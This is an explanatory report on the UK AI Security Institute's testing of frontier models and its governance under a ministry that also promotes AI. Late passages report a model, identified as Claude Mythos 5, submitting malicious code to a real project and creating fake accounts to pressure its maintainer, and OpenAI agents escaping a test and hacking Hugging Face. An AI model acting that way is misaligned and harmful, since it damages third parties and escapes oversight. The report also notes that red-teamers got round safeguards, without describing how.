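# The UK AI Security Institute's place in a government department that promotes AI

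## What the institute does and where it has sat in government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for dangerous abilities. They ask, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might escape the control of the people running it. From November 2023 to July 2026, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also led the government's plan to grow the economy through AI. The government then abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

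The institute's primary role is to test new AI models before and after their release, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). It also researches ways to make models safer, funds outside researchers and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

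The institute has no power over the companies whose models it tests. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that launched it under its original name, says that it is not a regulator and will not be responsible for any decision to release a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Rough notes that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026.

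### How an evaluation works

In the 2023 policy paper, ministers defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. It is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the public can use the model.

AISI cannot test every new model. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, explained that it chose models by their likely risk, which it estimated from factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. It also described its main methods. Automated tests put large sets of questions to a model and give a broad but shallow picture of its abilities. In agent tests, the model uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task with many steps. In red-teaming, specialists interact with the model and try to get dangerous help from it or break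 its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with an ordinary search engine.

These methods differ greatly in the time and work they need, and there is often little time before a launch. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes a pilot scheme that began with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Staff followed up a worrying result with another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability with several weeks of expert red-teaming. To save time, they designed the tests and drafted the report before they received the model. They gave each company and each test a code name, and only people on a named list could see the material.

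The company has to supply more than an early copy of its model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show the tester whether the model could have complied. AISI therefore asks for a second version without that training, a way to switch safeguards on and off, and regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best. Some companies have done much to meet these requests. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had given the institute its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. In 2026 AISI described itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can turn off the filters developers place around their models.

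AISI evaluated GPT-5.5, for example, a model that OpenAI launched in April 2026. OpenAI described the evaluation in the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a release. It gave AISI one version representative of what it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests related to cyberattacks.

AISI first measured what the model could do. On the hardest of its short cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% at least once in five attempts, against 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The margins of error were wide, about 13 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. AISI then tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range imitated a company's network and required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all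 the steps in one of ten attempts. It failed on another range, which simulated an industrial control system.

AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended business network by itself once someone had given it a way in. It cautioned that the ranges lacked many of the defences that real networks have.

The institute also tested the safeguards, and its specialists found a general way round them in six hours. OpenAI made several changes in response, but AISI could not confirm that they worked because the version it received for the final check had a configuration fault. OpenAI was free to launch the model anyway, and did so. It recorded the missing confirmation in the system card.

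The developer is thus among the first to learn the result and can act on the findings before launch. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists national security partners and international counterparts, along with AI companies, as those with whom AISI uses its findings. The public sees less, because AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test, and in 2024 it committed to publishing only a selection of its results. It did publish its own report on GPT-5.5, which appears in its list of publications beside similar reports on other models.

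In this work, the AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to tell governments about the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure, as its staff explained in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI during their work together in the summer of 2025, when the two teams met about once a week. This cooperation is voluntary, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported a case of a company withholding it in September 2026. Without the company's help, AISI can still test a model, but only after its public release.

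### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a team that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The team was first called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, during the AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, and kept Hogarth as chair.

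The taskforce's mission had three parts: to research and evaluate the safety of advanced AI, to find new uses for AI in the public sector, and to strengthen the UK's own capabilities in the technology. In November 2023 the government moved the safety work, along with the taskforce's researchers, to the new institute. The other two parts would "remain in DSIT as policy functions", according to the policy paper.

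The institute stayed in DSIT, though that wording could suggest it was leaving. Three months later the institute described itself as part of the department, and the UK government's website entry *AI Safety Institute* listed it as a "sub organisation" of DSIT. The division was therefore between teams within one ministry. It had a benefit, since the people who measured a model's dangers no longer shared a mission with the people looking for places to use it. But both groups still worked for the same secretary of state, then Michelle Donelan, who also signed the foreword to the policy paper.

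Ministers also linked safety to promotion, writing in the same paper that by making advanced AI safer the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" of it in Britain. On this view, the institute's testing supported the growth policy, so there was little reason to place the institute outside the department.

On 14 February 2025, under a Labour government, the institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers told the UK Parliament that its team was concentrating on serious risks "with security implications". In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, said that the institute, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption would all move to the Cabinet Office.

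Official websites still differ on which department the institute belongs to. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page lists AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, and the government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page is now a notice that DSIT "existed until 2026". In late November 2026, AISI's own website still listed DSIT as its host. Staff had updated other parts of the same page since the move, including the list of leaders, so the DSIT listing is probably an oversight, and it doesn't affect who is in charge.

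### Who answers to whom

A government department is staffed by civil servants and headed by a minister, usually a secretary of state, who answers to Parliament for its work. A directorate is a division of a department. It has no legal existence of its own, and its head answers to ministers through more senior officials. An arm's-length body is a public organisation that a department funds and oversees but does not run day to day.

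Under DSIT, AISI was a directorate. Its director answered to the department's senior civil servants, who answered to the secretary of state, who in turn answered to Parliament. The institute also had a chair from outside the civil service and an external advisory board. It compares itself to a startup and recruits from AI companies and universities, but none of this took it out of the chain of command. Ministers had created it through a policy paper rather than an Act of Parliament, and they could change it the same way.

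Since July 2026, responsibility for AISI has lain with the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. The same office houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the taskforce of 2023. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers gave the new taskforce the job of using AI to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, leads it. *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), a note on the appointment by the law firm Akin Gump, lists AISI among the subjects that Narayan had already handled in a more junior post.

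The government could have chosen a looser arrangement. In the same reorganisation, it announced a new agency to run civil service recruitment, pensions, security vetting and the government car service "at arm's length", but it made no such provision for testing AI models.

There are good reasons to keep the testers inside government. Some evaluations require secret knowledge, for instance about how weapons work or what hostile states can do, and ministers argued in 2023 that only governments could run them. A team inside government can also warn the people who would have to respond to a threat without first negotiating what it may share. These are strong arguments for a public body with security clearance and good connections in Whitehall, but weaker arguments for putting it under the minister responsible for AI and growth.

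The institute may find a product dangerous, but it answers to a minister who wants companies to build that product in Britain, public services to buy it and investors to fund it. A bad result therefore embarrasses the minister as well as the developer. In a 2024 account of their methods, the institute's staff wrote that outside evaluators often owe their legitimacy to their independence and to an "absence of conflicts of interest", including when they choose which risks to examine. They had the companies' interests in mind, and AISI is not part of any company it tests, but a minister can also have a stake in AI's success. Ministers answered this concern in 2023 by saying that safer models will find more users. That works well enough in a case like that of GPT-5.5, where the testers found a weakness and the developer began fixing it. It helps less when a finding is a reason to delay a launch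 or cancel a purchase, because the minister must then compromise on either safety or promoting AI.

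## How ministers can steer the institute through appointments, money, staff and publication

The minister responsible for AISI can influence who leads it, how much it spends, whom it hires and what it publishes. A minister who wanted to avoid bad news about an AI model could use these powers instead of ordering staff to change a result. DSIT's ministers had them until July 2026, and ministers in the Cabinet Office have them now. Much of their use is routine, such as setting a budget or filling a vacancy, but a minister who uses them to punish or prevent a finding is misusing them.

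### Leaders and their other jobs

AISI's director is a civil servant, and by law departments must normally fill civil service posts through fair and open competition. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement for the job, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year. Another of its advertisements, *Chief Research Officer*, was for a second senior post. In early 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on AISI.

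A minister cannot dismiss a civil servant at will, although senior officials can move a director to other work. The chair has less protection, because no law sets a term or grounds for removal. Labour kept Ian Hogarth, the chair chosen by the Conservatives, when it won the 2024 election, though it could have replaced him. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* still quoted him as chair after the institute changed its name in 2025.

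Removing a chair or director over an unwelcome test result would plainly be a misuse of ministers' power. Leaving an interim director in post can have a similar effect, because someone who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to upset ministers. Beaumont's interim appointment is not evidence that ministers intended this, since vacancies are common and competitions to fill them take time.

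Ministers can also give one person a post in the institute and another close to the prime minister. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. As adviser she worked on economic growth as well as national security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government wants companies to build data centres. She was therefore helping to attract the AI industry to Britain while also helping to lead the team looking for dangers in AI. In July the Cabinet Office was also recruiting an official who would spread AI tools across departments and work closely with Leung, according to Dunton's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026).

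Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Narayan leads. The Cabinet Office's announcement, made in the names of Narayan and the prime minister, did not mention a competition or a fixed term. Leung was also to take up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

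Leung's new roles are narrower than her old ones. She no longer runs the institute's technical work, and she advises the taskforce on security rather than growth. Holding both roles is useful because someone who knows the test results can warn the people who plan to use the models. But when the taskforce dislikes a finding, AISI's staff may need Leung, as their vice-chair, to defend them against colleagues she also advises. The government could reduce this conflict by publishing what each role involves and when she would step aside.

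Ties to companies raise a more familiar kind of conflict. People can manage it by staying out of decisions in which they have an interest, which is called recusal. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

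Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan dated 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before it let Clifford keep the post, how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to resolve. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it.

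Onwurah's questions matter for AISI because it recruits from AI companies and its staff may go back to them. She did not allege that Clifford had any influence over AISI, and ARIA does not test models for the government. Recusal works well when a conflict affects one decision, such as a single grant, but a senior figure at AISI with ties to a leading developer would have to stay out of much of the institute's work, including tests of that developer's rivals.

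The government also has Business Appointment Rules for senior officials and special advisers who leave for other jobs. On 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, published a review of these rules and recommended ways to modernise them. Because the rules apply to people who leave, they are of limited use when someone takes a private job while keeping a public one, as Clifford planned to do.

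### The budget

Parliament votes on a few large totals for each department, and the department divides them among its programmes, so Parliament does not vote on AISI's budget. In its budget memorandum for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) planned to spend £60 million on the institute's research and development, down from £69 million the year before. AISI's website gives a figure of £66 million a year, which matches neither.

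DSIT's budget for day-to-day spending and investment came to £16,127 million in 2026–27, which puts AISI's share at 0.37%. The year before, the share was 0.46% of £15,162 million. (Both totals leave out some unpredictable costs, such as provisions for currency movements, for which departments budget separately.)

Funding for earlier years is less clear. DSIT's (2024) memorandum for 2024–25 recorded a £6.5 million rise in other departments' contributions to the institute but gave no total. For 2023–24, the best-known figure is the £100 million that launched the original taskforce, but that was start-up money rather than a yearly budget.

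DSIT attributed the £9 million cut to the Spending Review, the government's multi-year spending plan, published in June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI's share was £240 million, out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) included the £240 million in its research budget for the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year for AISI.

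Ministers settled the figure in 2025, so they could not have been reacting to the tests of 2026, but it gives some indication of their priorities. DSIT's overall budget grew by about 6% in the year that AISI's fell by 13%. The unit that paid for public AI computing and bought stakes in British AI start-ups gained £150 million in investment money. Because AISI's funding came from the same £2 billion, testing competed with the projects that the plan existed to promote.

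The department could also move money during the year. DSIT warned in its 2026–27 memorandum that allocations might change and that ministers would decide how to redeploy unspent money. Some budgets are ring-fenced, which means a department can't use savings from them elsewhere without the Treasury's express permission. DSIT's ring-fenced budgets included £49.8 million for Sovereign AI, which invests in British AI companies. AISI's money was not ring-fenced, probably for the technical reason that the Sovereign AI ring-fence covered financial transactions such as loans and share purchases. DSIT also noted that the £60 million was not a firm spending commitment.

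Such changes were routine. In its memorandum for 2025–26, DSIT (2025) explained that a £139 million rise in one part of its budget was mainly early allocations that it expected to adjust later. The year before, DSIT had given up £539 million of its investment budget, partly because programmes such as public AI computing needed less money than expected. Its total underspend against its estimate for 2024–25, which the National Audit Office (2025) put at £735.5 million, was more than ten times AISI's annual budget.

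A minister could use this flexibility to cut the institute's funding without announcing it. Officials might hold up a contract until the end of the year, record an underspend and give the money to another programme. From outside, that would look much like slow hiring or a late delivery of computers. The strongest sign of misuse would be a reduction that came soon after an awkward finding and had no other good explanation. A reduction would also hurt people outside government, because the institute has put more than £15 million into research grants.

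In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That sum equals half of the institute's four-year settlement. It was part of a Budget package for AI safety and British technology firms, which Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put at more than £700 million. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, so the annual increase is uncertain.

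The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are worth more than AISI's new funding and give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose products the institute tests. The lab is separate from AISI, however, and the credits give the companies no control over the institute.

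### Hiring and pay

AISI competes for staff with the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that technical staff are its "most critical asset", and it has attracted them despite paying less than the private sector. It has also had to hire faster than the civil service usually does. Specialists in this field expect to start a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

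AISI took this problem to the Commission in 2024. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Commission can exempt an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that the institute had to start work quickly and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

The Commission agreed to pilot what it called "Class Approvals", which allowed AISI to hire a small number of people without open competition if the jobs and the selection method met set conditions. Candidates still went through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on the appointments, and the Commission then expanded the pilot and offered the approach to other organisations.

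The Commission publishes the senior appointments made in this way. Its list for April to September 2025 includes AISI's head of testing, appointed for 24 months, and its head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Both jobs were in Pay Band 2, which departments normally use for directors. The Commission's exceptions cover recruitment, not pay, but a department can pay a specialist more within the civil service scale by giving the job a high grade.

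Without the exceptions, AISI would have to hold a full competition for every specialist it hired, and good candidates could accept other offers before it ended. The effect would be gradual, because many of the institute's technical staff presumably came through ordinary competitions and people on fixed terms would stay until their terms ended. But the institute would find it harder to replace staff who left, or to build a new team quickly when models developed an unexpected ability.

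The Commission gave the allowance for these appointments to DSIT, not to AISI. A minister who wanted a weaker institute could therefore let officials use the allowance for other teams, or let fixed terms lapse. The minister could also lend AISI's engineers to projects that bring AI into public services. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute against leading such work because it would overstretch the staff.

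Ministers could also abuse the exceptions to hire friends or political allies. The Commission's conditions and published lists guard against that, but not against a department failing to use the exceptions, because the Commission can only permit a hire, not require one.

### What the institute publishes

No Act of Parliament specifies which findings AISI must publish, and civil servants who work for ministers write its reports. DSIT says the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026. Only some of those models have their own public report.

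AISI publishes other results as part of a trend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared the abilities of models from year to year. Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to a summary by the technology news site DIGIT. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. These figures are good evidence of how fast the field is moving, but they are less help in working out which company's product is the most dangerous.

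Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Telling the developer first gives it time to fix a weakness before criminals learn about it, and AISI also needs to protect its test methods. Neither reason would justify hiding a result because it embarrassed a minister, for instance by exposing a flaw in a model the government was about to buy. When AISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell why. The institute could reduce this doubt by listing every model it tests and giving a brief reason whenever it withholds a result.

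AISI has published warnings as well as reassurance. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were improving even faster. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) repeated these findings to Parliament. Such warnings do ministers little harm and can even help to justify the institute's budget. Ministers have more to lose when the institute makes a mistake, as it did in July 2026.

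During a cybersecurity test that month, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI identified the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in its October 2026 follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and reported that no harm had resulted. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and had run the test with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

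Narayan told Parliament about the incident on 7 September, in a statement that also covered incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. By then AISI had stopped all relevant activity, investigated the incident and published the results. It was also restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring of its tests and strengthening the barriers between the models and outside systems.

The minister, Narayan, asked Parliament to remember that all the incidents had happened during testing or development, but also wrote that existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. This implies that the government's own testers had worked without precautions that were already available. That was a serious failing for an institute that advises others on AI security, and the institute's investigation and the minister's statement put it on the public record.

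This is evidence that AISI can report bad news about itself while under a minister's control, but it is limited because AISI investigated its own conduct and Parliament heard about it from the minister responsible. An institute investigating itself has a reason to focus on the model's behaviour rather than its own controls. The incident also affected someone outside government, who could have made it public, so staying silent would have been risky. AISI could more easily hide a failure confined to its own computers.

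### Committees and auditors

Members of Parliament examine departments' work through select committees, which can question ministers and publish what they learn. In her letter of 4 September, for example, Onwurah asked Narayan about Clifford's new job and about the OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She asked which rules required companies to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not ask about AISI's own incident, which Narayan described to Parliament three days later.

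A committee can ask only about what it knows, and it cannot make ministers follow its advice, but it can get useful facts published. DSIT listed AISI's £60 million in the 2026–27 memorandum in a table of research spending that Onwurah's committee had requested. Without that table, the memorandum would have given no separate figure for the institute.

The National Audit Office checks departments' accounts on behalf of Parliament. Its head gave DSIT's 2024–25 accounts a clean opinion, meaning that they presented a true and fair view of the department's finances. The opinion covered a group of organisations that spent billions of pounds, so it offers little assurance about an institute with a budget of tens of millions, and it did not assess the quality of AISI's tests. The auditors also study whether departments get value for money, and such a study could examine how the institute chooses models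 and how often its findings lead to fixes.

DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 gave Parliament little help with such questions. AISI came under the goal of "technology you can trust", whose only indicator was the percentage of adults who reported seeing potentially harmful material online. None of the ten main risks DSIT listed at the end of the year was about dangerous AI models. The department also reported that the share of businesses using AI had risen from 10% to 25% in two years. Parliament could use these figures to follow the spread of AI, but not to judge whether testing was keeping up with it.

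## One department that both promoted and tested AI

Sunak's government created DSIT in February 2023 to bring science, research and digital policy into one ministry. After Labour won the 2024 election, Peter Kyle became DSIT's secretary of state and also took charge of the government's own digital services. He asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who later took a role at Anthropic, to write a plan for growth through AI. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains his 50 recommendations.

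### What Clifford asked the government to do

Clifford urged ministers to "be on the side of innovators" and to judge each measure by whether it helped people attempt something new in Britain. He expected AI to keep improving quickly and thought investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much.

Clifford began with computing power, which developers need to train and run models. He wanted to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and small companies, to at least twenty times its capacity by 2030. He assumed that each pound spent on chips would by then buy eight times as much computing, so the chips would cost about two and a half times as much. In the AI Growth Zones he proposed, companies building data centres would get faster planning decisions and electricity connections.

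He asked the government to open at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers through a new National Data Library. He also wanted public bodies to try out AI products quickly and spread the ones that worked, with DSIT helping them to "move fast and learn things". Officials would meet AI companies' product teams to hear about upcoming releases and explain what the public sector needed.

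Clifford's most ambitious proposal was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in AI companies and offer them sites, data and help recruiting. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their technology. He wanted the country to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI".

The UK government (2025) announced that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was "throwing the full weight of Whitehall behind this industry" and would take forward all 50 recommendations. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), however, ministers agreed only partly with two of them, on a dataset of British media and on visas for graduates, and answered a third, on copyright, by pointing to a consultation. They gave most of the work to DSIT, where Kyle set up an AI Opportunities Unit to report to him on progress.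 He was now responsible for both that unit and the institute that looked for AI's dangers.

Clifford recommended that ministers keep funding the institute and let it grow, partly because its success gave Britain influence abroad. He also wanted them to decide quickly how to regulate frontier models, and to make "preserving the capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built a top priority of any new rules. Much of that collaboration was with AI companies, so a law that antagonised them would have conflicted with that priority.

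He called Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to regulation a source of strength. If existing regulators proved too cautious, he suggested, ministers could consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the legal power to license trials of AI products that other rules would prevent. He proposed no legal powers for AISI, but ministers wrote that "the government intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". They also promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models, which was meant to "help kickstart growth" as well as protect the public.

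By January 2026, the government had completed 38 of the 50 actions, according to its anniversary update, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Ministers credited five AI Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, although they also listed bringing the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. The Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500 million, and the NHS was using AI on a third of its chest X-rays. The infographic version of DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) put the country's AI computing capacity at 21 exaFLOPs, up from 2 in 2024, with a target of 420 by 2030. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.)

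The government made less progress on regulation. *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026), MLex's news summary of the update, says only some of the regulatory tasks were complete. Ministers reported AISI's funding, tests and research papers but did not mention the promised law or the plan to make AISI a statutory body.

### Three agreements with AI companies

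In 2025 DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three companies whose models AISI tests. These memoranda are statements of intent with no legal force. Each one covered both the use of the company's AI in public services and the company's cooperation with AISI.

Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025) on 13 February 2025. Its first practical commitment was to explore how AI could help people find government information and use public services online. Under the next clause, AISI would continue its research with Anthropic and work with the company to reduce security risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". The remaining clauses cover scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for British start-ups and universities.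 DSIT also hoped to learn from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models.

The UK government announced this agreement and AISI's new name together in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It credited the agreement to the new Sovereign AI unit, whose job was to win Britain a larger stake in the AI industry. The unit had therefore arranged a deal that included the work of the people testing that industry's products.

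Anthropic gained a public endorsement and a chance to show the government what its models could do. It later announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice on finding work and training. It described the assistant as one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. The two sides had agreed that the memorandum would not affect later purchasing decisions, and the choice of Anthropic is not evidence that it did. But DSIT now depended on Anthropic for a public service while DSIT's institute tested Anthropic's models.

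The OpenAI agreement followed in July 2025. Kyle signed it with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, according to OpenAI (2025). DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with the aim of faster economic growth. OpenAI and DSIT would look for ways to use advanced models in government and business, and the company might take part in AI Growth Zones. AISI appears in the last section, where the language is tentative and cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and joint research on safety.

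OpenAI's models already ran several of the tools in Humphrey, an AI assistant for civil servants, including one that sorts the public's responses to consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The memorandum offered OpenAI more public-sector users and possible sites for data centres, and offered DSIT possible investment. AISI's gain is harder to identify, because its staff and OpenAI's were working closely together that summer anyway.

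Google DeepMind's agreement, which DSIT published in December 2025, was more specific. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed it with Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, named after its main AI model. It would also give British scientists priority access to its research tools and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. It would give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", the firmest commitment to testing in the three documents, and share information with AISI about signs of accelerating AI progress and new security risks.

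This was the only memorandum with a fixed term and the only one with a clause on conflicts of interest. The term was 36 months, but DSIT lasted for only seven of them. In the clause, DSIT and Google said they did not intend to do anything that could create such a conflict in future procurement, and that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in competing for contracts. The clause covers risks such as Google helping to design a project and then bidding for it, but not the conflict that arises when a minister wants a company's software and investment while her own staff test its models.

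AISI signed a separate research agreement with the company at the same time. It covered AI's effects on the economy and the monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* described the agreement as an important part of DSIT's broader partnership with the company. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, likewise presented the research as part of a wider collaboration with the government.

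An agreement between Britain and the United States, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, similarly listed cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart alongside promoting exports of chips, data centres and AI models. DSIT (2025) credited the agreement with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November 2025 alone, about 400 times AISI's planned research budget for 2026–27. A minister weighing a dispute with an American developer had to consider that investment as well as the test result.

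### How ministers described the institute's purpose

When Kyle announced AISI's new name in February 2025, he said the changes were "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". He also said a government's main job was to keep its citizens safe. The government said in the same announcement that it expected the institute to raise public confidence in AI and so "drive its uptake across the economy". The anniversary update of January 2026 called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth".

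Narayan, then Minister for AI Opportunities, a junior post at DSIT, developed this argument the following month in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that people too often saw a trade-off between adoption and safety, and that he was more interested in where the two overlapped. He named AISI as one of the "building blocks of trust".

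In March 2026 Narayan made the link to growth more directly. A member of Parliament had asked whether the department's methods for modelling the risks of frontier AI were adequate. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI worked with national security officials and other experts to "ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth", while also working with companies to assess and manage risks. He said AISI's role was also to make risk evaluation more rigorous, but he did not say whether the existing methods were adequate.

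Narayan's written answer was an odd description of an institute whose evaluators test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. Anyone who learned about AISI from it would have thought that promoting AI was part of the institute's job. The answer was not an instruction to staff, though, and AISI did not start testing models for their contribution to growth.

Ministers continued to make the connection after they abolished DSIT. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) called public safety his "non-negotiable priority" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Twelve days later, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI as part of a security package that it said would give investors confidence and help drive adoption.

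### The case for sharing a department

Ministers' main argument, as in 2023, was that people are more willing to use a technology they trust. Clifford cited precedents in Britain's financial technology and cybersecurity industries, where he thought well-designed rules and supervised trials had helped companies grow. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs in July 2026 that many firms were using AI only in shallow ways, partly because they were unsure how far to go (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

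This is a good reason to test AI, but the link between AISI's tests and ordinary adoption is weak. McDougall also said that firms needed support and feared becoming tied to one supplier. A report on whether a model could attack a computer network would do little to help a small firm with those worries. Business use of AI rose quickly while DSIT existed, but ministers have not shown that AISI's work contributed. Trust also depends on people believing the tester would publish bad news, which is easier to believe when the tester is outside the department promoting the product.

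The argument about shared expertise has better evidence behind it, because the growth plan directly strengthened the institute. Clifford had asked the government to recruit AI specialists as actively as the leading companies do. DSIT then created a recruitment team that included people from X and Google DeepMind, and in January 2026 it credited the team with helping to build AISI's technical staff.

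AISI and DSIT also began a research programme on secure computing for AI with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber defence and is part of GCHQ, not DSIT. AISI has also worked with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI and with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Sharing a department may have made cooperation easier, but AISI did not need to share one with other experts to work with them.

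Another possible advantage was bargaining power, because a company that wants to sell to the government, or needs its help to build a data centre, has a reason to cooperate with the government's testers. But AISI had worked with OpenAI and Google DeepMind before either company signed a memorandum, and Narayan attributed AISI's access to models to the skill of its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from pre-release testing despite its memorandum and its work on GOV.UK.

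Ministers could also argue that one secretary of state could act on AISI's findings without persuading another department. DSIT was responsible for online safety law, for example, and it sought powers to extend that law to AI chatbots it did not cover. Narayan cited bereaved parents' testimony as one reason for moving fast. He said AISI had helped the government understand risks to children, but he gave no example of a test result that had prompted the change.

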